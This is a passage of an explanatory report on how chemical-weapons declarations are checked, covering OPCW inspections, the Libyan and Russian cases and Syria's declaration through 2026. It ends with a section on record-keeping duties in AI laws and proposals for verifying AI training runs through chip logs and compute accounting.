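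Civilian chemical companies face stricter record-keeping rules than former weapons factories. A pesticide maker may have to keep records even where a former nerve agent factory does not. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard, while industry uses many of the chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3. Each year, governments report on the plants that handle significant amounts of these chemicals, and national laws require the companies to keep the supporting records. American rules require them to do so for five years.

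The difference makes sense if the purpose is to check last year's figures, because inspectors return regularly to industrial plants, while a weapons plant is supposed to close for good. But the annex also requires states to name the civilian plants that made Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals for weapons at any time since 1946, and a five-year rule would have preserved very little evidence of that production.

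Even recent records can be hard to reconcile. In their declarations for 2023, members reported 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to one another that were large enough to need declaring, and the two governments' figures disagreed for 567 of them (70 percent). Many of these discrepancies probably have ordinary causes, such as different customs codes or a shipment that left in December and arrived in January. Reporting was much better for Schedule 1 chemicals, with both governments reporting 28 of 29 transfers, but these transfers are few and governments have to announce them in advance. A mismatch between two governments' records of weapons shipped in 1958 is therefore only weak evidence that one of them is lying.

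### How inspectors check declared sites

Inspectors visit a weapons depot soon after the state declares it. The staff give them a list of the buildings and the number of items of each type in each one. The inspectors then choose whether to count everything at the depot, the contents of certain buildings or all the munitions of one type. They can seal the stock as they go and pick munitions for sampling, tagging each one so that any attempt to swap it would show. After the first inventory they can return at 48 hours' notice.

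The weapons then go to a destruction plant, which inspectors can access whenever it is destroying weapons. They confirm each delivery, watch the process and check what comes out. The OPCW therefore checks a declared stock at least twice, in storage and during destruction, so a state that declared 1,000 shells but had only 900 would have difficulty hiding the shortage.

Inspectors first inspect a state's production plants between 90 and 120 days after the convention takes effect for that state. They confirm that production has stopped, check the list of buildings and equipment, and install seals and monitoring devices. They can return to each plant up to four times a year until the state has destroyed it or converted it to peaceful use.

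The annex's list of purposes for that first inspection does not include confirming how much the plant once produced. A state must declare the tonnage, but the OPCW has no routine procedure for checking it the way the IAEA checked South Africa's enrichment records. If inspectors notice a contradiction, the OPCW's director-general can ask the government to explain it. If the explanation doesn't resolve it, the director-general must inform the Executive Council, the 41 member states that oversee the organisation's work.

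The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative events in which teams verify the contents of declarations. The OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections of weapons sites and industry between 1997 and mid-2014. These inspections gave it far more evidence about whether declarations were correct than about whether they were complete.

### Clarification requests and challenge inspections

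Investigating something that a state has not declared usually requires another member to act. That member can ask the suspected state for clarification, directly or through the Executive Council. The state has ten days to reply, but nobody can force it to give a useful answer.

The stronger measure is a challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote to stop it within 12 hours. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival in the country. It can negotiate over the boundary of the site and cover sensitive equipment, but it must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival.

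A government could therefore have about five days to prepare, compared with the nine hours that Soviet escorts had to get American inspectors to a missile base. Five days is long enough to drive away a few truckloads of shells, but cleaning every trace of agent from a building would be harder. In Iraq, inspectors found traces of the nerve agent VX on production equipment six years after the 1991 war.

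No member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024. Inspectors have practised the procedure, and the OPCW announced in August 2001 that they had completed a trial in the United States. US administrations have repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but have never requested a challenge inspection to settle the question.

A government may hesitate to request an inspection because it may have to reveal how it learned of the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can present the result as proof of innocence, as Iraq did with the negative samples from Al Hakam. The accused state might also retaliate with a request of its own. Caution may be sensible in each case, but the longer nobody uses the procedure, the more a first request will look like an accusation rather than a routine check.

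*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. An inspection would at least have required the coalition to name a place and let chemists test its suspicions. Inspectors might still have faced obstruction, because Syria was at war and had powerful allies.

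### The declared stockpiles

Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, along with 417,833 unfilled munitions and other items. Russia declared almost 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the weight. The others were Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Syria and a country that has asked the OPCW not to name it, which most experts believe is South Korea.

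The original deadline for destroying all chemical weapons was 2007, with extensions possible until 2012. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared weapons on 7 July 2023. The OPCW says that members have destroyed all declared stockpiles.

Fourteen states declared 97 production plants, and have since destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23. Seven of these states, including Britain, France, China and Iran, declared no stockpile of their own. The duty to declare past production therefore revealed programmes that a declaration of current weapons alone would not have shown. It also gave the OPCW a list of the places where a programme could most easily restart.

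India's declaration was more surprising, because India and Pakistan had jointly stated in August 1992 that neither had chemical weapons. In June 1997, two months after the convention took effect, India declared a stockpile, which turned out to be about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent. India had destroyed all of it by 2009. India joined the convention voluntarily, but it probably would not have contradicted its own public statement if the convention had not required a declaration.

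### Stocks found later in Albania and Libya

Albania joined the convention at the start but did not report a stockpile until March 2003, a few months after its army found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard, in mountain bunkers. The communist government had apparently acquired it from China in the 1970s, and later governments seem to have had no records of it.

The convention requires a state that finds weapons after its first declaration to report them, secure them and destroy them under inspection. Albania did so with American money, and in July 2007, a few months after its deadline, it became the first country to finish destroying its stockpile.

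If China did supply the mustard, its declaration under the 1946 rule should have revealed the stock much earlier. China was also a founding member, so it would have had to declare any transfer of more than 1 tonne of a chemical in one year. The allowance for missing records ends in 1970. After such a declaration, the OPCW could have asked Albania where the mustard was. Members' declarations are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether China reported such a transfer.

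Libya's omission was harder to excuse. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes in December 2003, and Libya joined the convention early the next year. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard in bulk containers, a much larger quantity of chemicals for making agents, and more than 3,500 empty bombs. Inspectors verified the stock, and western governments praised Libya as a model of voluntary disarmament. Libya had destroyed about half the mustard when its equipment broke down in February 2011, the month the uprising against Gaddafi began.

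After Gaddafi's fall, the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more chemical weapons. In January 2012 inspectors confirmed that these were several hundred artillery shells and a few bombs, filled with mustard. They held only a small fraction of the amount of agent in the declared stock, but the shells were more useful militarily than mustard in tanks because an army could fire them immediately. Libya finished destroying its mustard in early 2014, and in 2016 the remaining chemicals went to Germany for destruction.

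For seven years inspectors had correctly confirmed what Libya showed them. A material balance would not have revealed the hidden shells either, because inspectors had no outside production figure to compare with Libya's. The shells were discovered only when the people who had hidden them lost power, much as East Germany's undeclared SS-23 missiles were discovered after the Berlin Wall fell.

### Russia and the Novichok agents

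The longest dispute over a declaration concerns Novichok, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s onwards. In September 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at the state institute responsible, revealed in a Moscow newspaper that the programme had continued while Soviet diplomats were negotiating the ban. The Russian authorities arrested him for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994. Russia has since denied that it ever had a programme of that name, although the charge against Mirzayanov suggests that what he disclosed was real.

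In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok agent, and Britain asked the OPCW to check their finding. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed it and found the chemical to be very pure, but did not say who had made it. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

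Novichok agents were not on the convention's schedules at the time, and members added them in November 2019. Their absence would not have justified leaving a stock out of a declaration, because the convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is for a permitted purpose and in a suitable quantity. The annex requires a state to supply information about unlisted chemicals, including their toxicity, so that members can decide where to list them.

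The rules on past development are weaker. A plant that can make less than 1 tonne a year does not count as a production facility. A state could comply by declaring a laboratory as a site for developing chemical weapons and giving its address and the general scope of its work, without mentioning the new agents. If Soviet chemists made only small batches and used them all up in tests, Russia might have had little to declare beyond the laboratory. If Russia kept any of the agents as a weapon after 1997, even a few grams, it was breaking the convention.

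Russia has not published its declaration, so outsiders cannot tell which of these applies. The United States has argued for years that the declaration is incomplete, citing undeclared agents, munitions and facilities. It has an interest in making that case, but other evidence supports its claim. A Russian banker, Ivan Kivelidi, died in 1995 from what appears to have been the same kind of agent, and a Russian state chemist told investigators that he had sold poison from his laboratory. This makes the denial of any such programme very hard to believe, but it does not prove that the government kept a stock, since a chemist could have stolen or made a small amount.

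In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the OPCW again confirmed a Novichok-type agent. Britain and 44 other members formally asked Russia for clarification in October 2021, and Russia replied with questions of its own. Nobody requested a challenge inspection after either attack. Choosing a site to inspect would have been difficult, because a perfume bottle can hold enough agent for an assassination.

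No accounting system could have found an amount as small as one gram, which is about one part in 40 billion of the stockpile that Russia declared. The convention's declarations are suited to finding stocks large enough to fight a war with, and there is no public evidence that Russia hid a stock of that size.

### Whether the convention bound only the willing

A sceptic can argue that the declarations mostly recorded decisions that governments had already made. In 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, and in 1987 the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped producing chemical weapons. Governments that wanted to keep chemical weapons could stay out of the convention, as North Korea and Egypt have, or join and lie, as Libya did. Under Bashar al-Assad, Syria never supplied a declaration that the OPCW would accept as accurate and complete.

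That argument is strong on motive, but an inventory was more useful in practice than it implies. The convention set destruction targets of 1 percent after three years, 20 percent after five and 45 percent after seven, and measuring those percentages required a total. Foreign governments that helped to pay for Russia's destruction plants needed to know which agents were in which depots. The United States and Russia could also each see, year by year, that the other was destroying its weapons. Congress had not ordered the destruction of binary weapons, a newer type that the United States began to produce in 1987, and the country might well have kept them without a treaty.

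The targets also gave a dishonest state a reason to declare too little, because a smaller total is cheaper and quicker to destroy. The convention relies on other members to challenge false declarations, but they have been more willing to publish accusations than to ask for inspections, which benefits a government that does not mind being suspected.

Some recent allegations involve weapons that a history of past production would not reveal. Matiashe (2026) reports in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* that the Executive Council is examining claims that Sudan's army used chemicals such as chlorine in the war that began in April 2023. Cities use chlorine to purify drinking water, so an army can acquire some without building a weapons plant. Sudan had a seat on the Council, but on 24 November 2026 members approved a membership without it for the term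 starting in May 2027.

Even so, a false declaration can leave people safer than no declaration. Libya still had its hidden shells in 2011, but by then inspectors had watched it crush its empty bombs and destroy about half of its declared mustard agent. If Gaddafi had declared nothing, the whole stockpile would still have been in the country when the civil war began.

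## Syria's chemical declaration, 2013 to 2026

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed about 1,400 people. The United States threatened to bomb Syria in response. Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention, declare its entire stockpile and let other countries help destroy it (Kimball 2026, *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*). Bashar al-Assad's government joined on 14 September, and the Convention's duties, including the duty to declare past weapons production back to 1946, applied to Syria a month later.

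The threat of air strikes led Syria to submit a declaration within weeks, though its government had not otherwise chosen to disarm. Assad had reason to declare enough to prevent an attack, but not necessarily everything.

### What Syria declared

Syria declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to al-bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks* (2025). The OPCW now counts 26 declared locations. Foreign ships took 1,308 tonnes of chemicals out of Syria by mid-2014. Most were ingredients, and the only finished agent was about 20 tonnes of mustard. Syria declared no sarin, but its forces mixed sarin from two ingredients shortly before use, so the lack of a finished stock was not suspicious in itself.

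The OPCW has since verified the destruction of all the chemicals removed in 2014 and of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. This destruction did reduce what Assad's army could use, but it covered only what Syria had listed, and the OPCW had doubts about that list from the start.

### The Declaration Assessment Team

In 2014 the OPCW set up a small group of experts, the Declaration Assessment Team, to check Syria's declaration. The team asked for original documents, interviewed people who had worked on the programme and took samples at declared sites. It then asked Syrian officials, in repeated rounds of talks, to explain any discrepancies. If they could not explain one, the team recorded it as an "outstanding issue".

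Syria often answered questions about its declaration by amending it. In 2014 it added a plant that had made ricin, a poison from castor beans, and by 2021 it had amended the declaration 17 times. Each amendment made the declaration more accurate but also showed that the previous version had been incomplete. UNSCOM had seen the same pattern in Iraq.

Inspectors learned less from the interviews than they might have because witnesses did not appear free to contradict the official account. Reuters reported in 2017 that Syrian military officials had told witnesses to change their statements halfway through interviews.

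### Three of the outstanding issues

The OPCW keeps the team's detailed findings confidential. Its public statements and press reports nevertheless give a fair idea of several issues.

One issue concerned a production plant that Syria had declared but said it had never used to make chemical weapons. In late 2020 the OPCW said that samples and other information gathered since 2014 indicated that someone had produced nerve agent there, filled weapons with it, or both. The OPCW asked Syria to declare which agents it had handled at the plant and how much of each. Chemical traces could disprove Syria's figure of zero but, like the swabs from North Korea, could not establish the correct amount.

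The second issue began in September 2020, when inspectors sampled some large storage containers and laboratories found an undiluted chemical warfare agent in the samples. A trace on a wall might have come from a small experiment or a contaminated tool, but this finding was harder to explain because a few grams of agent would not need a large container. The team planned to discuss the finding in Damascus in 2021, but Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, and the talks did not take place.

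The third group of questions was about quantities. Syria said it had converted about 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones and then used or destroyed them. According to Reuters, inspectors could not account for these bombs and thought the army might still have them. Syria also said at one point that it had used up 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of mustard in research. Inspectors did not find this credible, because research needs only a fraction of such amounts. The claimed 70 tonnes of mustard was about three and a half times the amount Syria handed over in 2014.

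Syria removed weapons from its accounts by citing "research" and "conversion", and, as with unilateral destruction, no inspector saw what happened to them. The claims are also convenient because inspectors cannot count a converted bomb that has since exploded. However, Syria could have given the same answers because its records were poor, as might have happened with Iraq's figure for bombs dropped on Iran.

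### Why only seven issues were resolved

By May 2026 the OPCW had reported 26 outstanding issues and resolved seven of them. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) states that the other 19 involve large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that inspectors have not verified.

There had also been 19 open issues in December 2020, out of 22. Four more were resolved over the next few years, but inspectors opened four new ones because more sampling gave them more results to ask about. The number of open issues therefore stayed the same even though the team kept working.

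The main difficulty was that Syria controlled the information the team needed to settle a question. Inspectors could show by sampling that a statement was wrong, but to correct it they needed production logs or a frank conversation with the people in charge. Assad's government had little reason to provide either. An honest answer about the plant that had supposedly never operated would have raised the question of where its products went. By then investigators were also collecting evidence on who had used sarin in the civil war, so an accurate production history could have helped a prosecutor.

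In *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (October 2025), the OPCW's governing council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former government. Russia instead blamed the OPCW's staff, telling the Security Council in September 2026 that they could have settled the questions much earlier but had dragged out the process to put pressure on Syria. The visa dispute and what inspectors found once they had access make Russia's account hard to accept.

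### The 2020 deadline and the loss of voting rights

Before 2024, the strongest evidence against the declaration came from chemical attacks during the war. In April 2020 an OPCW investigation team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, dropping sarin in two of the attacks and chlorine on a hospital in the third.

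Syria was supposed to have given up everything needed to make sarin by 2014. It had either kept some back or made more later, so either way its declaration was false by 2017. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) explains that the OPCW's Executive Council itself treated later attacks as proof that Syria's earlier declarations and destruction had not covered the whole programme.

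On 9 July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to take three steps:

- declare the places where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had, along with its production plants
- resolve every outstanding issue with its original declaration.

Syria completed none of them. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation. Syria could still attend meetings and submit papers, and all its duties under the Convention continued.

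Losing its rights at the OPCW was a mild penalty for a government under heavy sanctions and accused of gassing its own citizens. But Syria could recover those rights only when the OPCW's director-general reported that it had completed all three steps. Assad would have had to disclose evidence of war crimes to regain Syria's vote, so it is not surprising that he declined.

### Access after Assad's fall

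Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Syria remained bound by the same obligations, but the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, had no reason to protect the Assad government's account. The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, met him in Damascus on 8 February 2025. The delegation included a member of the team that identifies the perpetrators of chemical attacks. The OPCW had not previously been able to bring anyone from that team into Syria.

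In June 2025 the OPCW moved the Declaration Assessment Team's work into a new Office of Special Missions. The office also investigates alleged attacks, identifies perpetrators and handles destruction, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). Combining these tasks makes sense because the same evidence often bears on several of them. For example, a bomb fragment from a village can help show what a factory made.

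The OPCW had information suggesting that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 Syria had declared might have been involved in chemical weapons work. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 places, taken 19 samples and concluded that at least four sites might have to be declared. At that pace they would need roughly five more years to visit the rest, although they are presumably visiting the most promising ones first.

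At one site, OPCW inspectors found decaying barrels buried in the soil. Samples from August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. The inspectors returned in January 2026, took four more samples from the barrels, and found a second agent. The OPCW did not name either agent in its report. Interviews with former weapons experts also supported the OPCW's earlier conclusion that Assad's government had not declared the whole programme.

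### Sixty thousand pages

On 15 January 2026, the new authorities gave the OPCW 34 sealed cardboard boxes of documents. On 4 March they handed over three more boxes, containing over 7,500 pages, and the OPCW scanned and returned those pages. By June, Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, put the total at more than 60,000 pages, as Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* reported. That is a small fraction of what UNSCOM collected from the Iraqi chicken house in 1995, but the new Syrian government wanted inspectors to read its documents.

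The Convention did not require Syria to keep these files. The OPCW tried to make up for that in December 2025 by sending the new authorities a formal note, which repeated that they needed to preserve declared and suspected sites and supply copies of all documents and archives, along with information about any electronic devices found there. By then, any papers that Assad's officials had wanted to destroy were probably gone. The remaining files survived because the government collapsed in less than two weeks, before anyone had destroyed them.

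The OPCW has also asked for logs, daily reports and flight records from military locations. These could be more reliable than the weapons programme's own summaries, because a clerk at an air base had to record take-offs whatever the aircraft was carrying.

The contents of the 60,000 pages are less clear. The OPCW said in its May 2026 report that it would inform members of the results once it had analysed the documents. They may not yield a production total, since Iraq's much larger archive did not.

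### The weapons found in May 2026

In early May 2026 an OPCW team went to several undeclared locations near the northern coast and in central Syria. It found dozens of chemical munitions, chemicals, equipment and thousands more pages of documents. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said the teams had located more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, as well as raw ingredients for sarin, according to the Emirati radio station Hit 96.7.

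The types matter more than the number, because Assad's government had kept undeclared munitions of the same types that investigators had connected with its attacks. Some bombs were the kind dropped on Ltamenah in March 2017 and on Khan Shaykhun, where sarin killed dozens of people the following month. The rockets were the same type as those fired at Ghouta in 2013.

Russia told the Security Council in September that inspectors should not automatically blame the former government for whatever they found. It argued that armed groups had held much of Syria during the war and that the Islamic State had also used chemical weapons. The fighting may have made it hard to tell who controlled a particular depot. But a rebel group without aircraft would have had little use for aerial bombs, and the matching types and official papers also suggest that the weapons were the former government's.

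On 15 June Syria amended its declaration to add another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two storage facilities at Qutayfah and Homs where it was keeping what had been found. In August inspectors confirmed that the inventories matched the new declaration and watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council on 3 September that this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, meeting transcript, 2026).

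The 42 bombs were empty, so workers could crush or cut them without neutralising any agent. That is why they could be destroyed first. If they were among the 2,000 bombs that Assad's government claimed to have converted, they would be about 2 percent of that total.

In November the Syrian state news agency published two further reports. Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, quoted a Syrian minister announcing the verified destruction of a first chemical missile. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, summarised a speech that Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor, gave the next day. According to the summary, which does not mention a missile, she referred to the 42 bombs and said that early that month inspectors had identified what they believed to be equipment connected with producing or using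 chemical weapons.

### Why the discoveries closed no issues

In September 2026, after the discoveries and the amended declaration, members of the Security Council were still citing 19 unresolved issues. Finding 70 undeclared munitions proves that the old declaration left things out, as the OPCW already believed, but it does not show how much nerve agent a plant made or what happened to 70 tonnes of mustard. To close an issue, inspectors need an explanation that fits all the evidence. For the larger quantities, they will probably have to find that explanation in the papers or hear it from the people who ran the programme.

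The OPCW had been unable to confirm Syria's declaration since 2014. Within a few years, its inspectors had evidence that parts of it were false, because they could visit declared plants and one good sample was enough to contradict a statement. They did not reach these munitions until 2026 because the bombs were hidden at sites Syria had never listed, and sampling at declared sites would not have led to them. To find them, inspectors needed information from documents and former staff, and a government willing to open other sites.

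The OPCW's years of questions had seemed fruitless, but they proved useful when it gained access. It had a list of what it did not know, its own samples, and notes of what Syrian officials had said, so it could ask former scientists specific questions. The open issues had also kept other governments from treating the removal of 1,308 tonnes as the end of the matter.

The OPCW restored Syria's rights before Syria had answered every question. In November 2025 its members let the Executive Council decide on the basis of progress, instead of waiting for all three steps from 2020. The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal sponsored by 67 countries. Abdulghany points out that the decision did not accept Syria's declaration as complete, and that all the remaining duties still apply. This was sensible treatment of a government that was revealing its predecessor's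 secrets. Under the old rule, Syria would have stayed suspended because its new government had not explained things it may be unable to explain.

### Missing cylinders and bombed sites

A cooperative government can lose evidence too. In late January 2026, inspectors visited locations in the Aleppo area, including one that Syria had reported to the OPCW, from which 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared. The army command opened an investigation and shared preliminary findings, but in May the OPCW was still waiting for a full explanation. The OPCW did not state in its public report what the cylinders held. Syrian helicopters had dropped chlorine cylinders in earlier attacks, but cylinders can also be sold for scrap or have harmless uses.

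In 2021 Assad's government told the OPCW that an air strike had destroyed two cylinders connected with a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. They had been hit about 60 kilometres from where inspectors had last examined them, and Syria had not told the OPCW it was moving them. The new government deserves more trust because it reported its problem and is investigating it, but in both cases inspectors lost access to objects they wanted to examine.

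After Assad fell, Israel did much wider damage by bombing known chemical weapons stocks to keep them out of what its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, called "the hands of radicals". The worry was reasonable in the confusion of December 2024, but inspectors could not observe the losses, as at Iran's bombed nuclear sites, and fire and rubble may have ruined papers along with the weapons. Olabi said in September 2026 that repeated Israeli attacks had also led to cancelled visits and at times stopped the work completely. OPCW staff had already left Syria on 17 March because of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February, and they returned only after conditions improved.

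Destroying weapons quickly can also destroy some evidence. Leaking or poorly guarded weapons are dangerous, so in October 2025 the OPCW allowed Syria to destroy some of them on the spot in exceptional cases. Russia called this a dangerous precedent. The OPCW responds that each plan must include verification and preserve evidence of past attacks. Inspectors lose little evidence if they photograph and sample a shell before it is destroyed.

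In *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, Flatoff (2026) quotes Katoub, Syria's ambassador, as doubting that the country will ever "have a 100-percent accurate declaration", partly because of the air strikes. This assessment is candid and probably correct. The Convention requires a full declaration and sets no margin of error, so the OPCW's members will eventually have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. Russia already wants the file closed quickly, while France said in June that the discoveries were only beginning to reveal how much Assad had hidden.

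## Record-keeping in AI laws and treaty proposals, 2023 to 2026

No treaty yet requires a state to declare the AI models it has trained or to keep records of how it trained them. The closest existing requirements apply to companies, under national and European laws meant to protect the public. If governments negotiated an agreement on AI, these company records would probably be among the first things inspectors asked to see.

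### What developers must already keep

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Since August 2025, a company that puts a general-purpose model (the kind behind chatbots) on the EU market has had to document how it trained and tested the model. Some open models are exempt. The documentation covers the origin of the training data, the amount of computing, the training time and the energy used. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request it.

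A code of practice accompanies the Act, and Krawec describes it as voluntary measures that developers can use to show they comply. Companies that sign it promise to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, and records of serious incidents for at least five years. The Act itself sets a ten-year period only for the EU representatives of foreign developers.

The AI Act also applies to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Their developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, which includes documenting those models. According to the Commission's guidelines, a developer that no longer has some information about its training data, or could recover it only with disproportionate effort, may say so and justify the gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar allowance for weapons transfers before 1970. The requirement to document older models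 is the closest that current AI law comes to a historical declaration, though it applies to companies and only to models they have released.

American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both cover developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention rule does not by itself entitle anyone outside the company to see the full version.

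New York's law was stricter when the governor first signed it on 19 December 2025. The National Law Review reported that developers had to keep their unredacted safety protocols for as long as a model was deployed, plus five years, and also had to keep information on their tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) adds that they had to make unredacted documents available to the state's attorney general and homeland security division. Developers also had to keep an outside auditor's yearly summary report for the life of the model plus five years.

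New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the first version, a developer that deployed a model for eight years would have had to keep its protocols for 13 years, until five years after deployment ended. The amended version requires only five years in total, so the developer could presumably delete some of its records while customers were still using the model. The IAEA's five-year minimum for nuclear plants has the same weakness.

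New York will also receive some information directly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that developers must notify a new office in the state's financial regulator within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident occurred. Another law firm, Davis Polk, notes that large developers must also assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally and send the regulator summaries of these assessments, normally every three months. The regulator will therefore have its own copy of these reports, much as each government had copies of the other's notices under START.

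China's rules focus on services offered to the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to explain the source, size and type of their training data if the authorities ask during an inspection, but set no period for keeping the underlying records. Labelling rules in force since September 2025 allow a service to supply AI-generated material without a visible label to users who request it, provided the service keeps the related logs for at least six months.

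These laws mostly require summaries written for a regulator. None of them requires developers to keep training logs or intermediate versions of the model, which are the nearest equivalents to a reactor's logbook. The AI Act's documentation duty also covers only models on the market, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, which rival governments would probably most want to know about.

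### Recording training as it happens

The first detailed scheme for international inspectors dates from 2023. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed using the chips themselves to create the record. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and Shavit's method follows those changes:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights and computes a hash of it, the same kind of short fingerprint that researchers used to protect the Norwegian reactor's files.
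2. The developer stores a transcript of the training run, including the data and settings it used.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots match a declared transcript. They can do this by repeating a stretch of the training and comparing the result.
4. A directory of chip owners makes it harder for anyone to collect a large number of chips that inspectors do not know about.

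To lie about its training, a developer would need a false transcript that led to the real snapshots. This should be difficult, but nobody had proved how difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such methods, still describes them as "nascent" and cites Shavit's view that a secure and efficient version needed more research.

Repeating a training run may not give exactly the same weights, because computers round their results and the rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add numbers. Even a tiny difference in the weights produces a completely different hash, so an honest developer could fail the test. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a geometric fingerprint for the weights, so that a later inspector can link a saved copy to it without every digit having to match. The scheme uses a different fingerprint for the training data, which would let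 an inspector check a single fragment of the data.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design called FlexHEG, in which an extra processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case would record how much computing the chip has done and which data it used. The survey finds that today's commercial security features fall well short of what is needed to withstand a government with physical access to the chips, though the gap is narrowing.

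All of these methods must be running during training. Shavit's inspections would cover the previous few months of activity, and Shavit warned that it might be impossible to refit or even locate chips already sold. The scheme would therefore cover activity after an agreement begins and require a list of current chip holders.

### Accounting for chips and their use

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined whether governments would accept such checks. Baker, then at Stanford University, concluded that with enough preparation the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those negotiators had managed in nuclear treaties. States that once disclosed the locations of their missile bases could probably accept disclosing their data centres.

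Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, including the one under the INF Treaty. That assessment is too favorable to the INF Treaty, whose inspectors never found the 72 SS-23 missiles in eastern Europe. Baker also acknowledges that earlier IAEA inspections repeatedly missed undeclared plants because they concentrated on declared ones.

Baker recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it when governments are willing, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. This is good advice for inspections, which governments can tighten later, but it works less well for records. If a limited system leaves out training logs for its first three years, a stronger system cannot recover them in the fourth year. Baker's plan would verify current chips and future training but would not require governments to declare earlier runs.

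*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts with a count of chips, which serves as a baseline declaration of present holdings. States would report where their chips are, inspectors would visit, and cameras or devices on the chips would then show whether any had moved.

For activity after that date, Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done, and inspectors verify the entries, for example by rerunning some of the work. The operator then tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour) are too few for a banned training run. Like the IAEA's material balance, this accounting begins with an opening entry. Scher and Thiergart also note that rerunning work requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which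 they call "a tall order".

Krawec applies the IAEA's tools more directly, assessing 24 of them for use on AI. One is the inventory list that nuclear plants submit for their material balances. The AI version would be a confidential list of the hardware in use at a data centre, down to the memory and cooling systems. It too would describe present holdings. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand it. Krawec thinks a voluntary scheme is more feasible, and this would add summaries of computing use from companies willing to publish them.

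Krawec gives the highest rating to a third tool, a public database of news reports, company announcements, research papers and hardware shipments. Independent researchers could start it without any government's consent. Krawec presents it mainly as a way to follow current developments, but if started now and preserved, it could later help inspectors test a state's account of these years. It would still contain little about secret projects.

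### How long to keep the data, and the cost

Inspectors who want to rerun part of a training job need its data, and those who want to check how a company used its chips may need the prompts that customers sent. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some of this material will be medical records or classified intelligence. They suggest five ways to reduce the risk, which an agreement could combine:

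- exempt customers who own only small amounts of data
- let data owners keep their own logs and submit them when asked
- store the data for a short time, perhaps only days, if inspectors find no discrepancies
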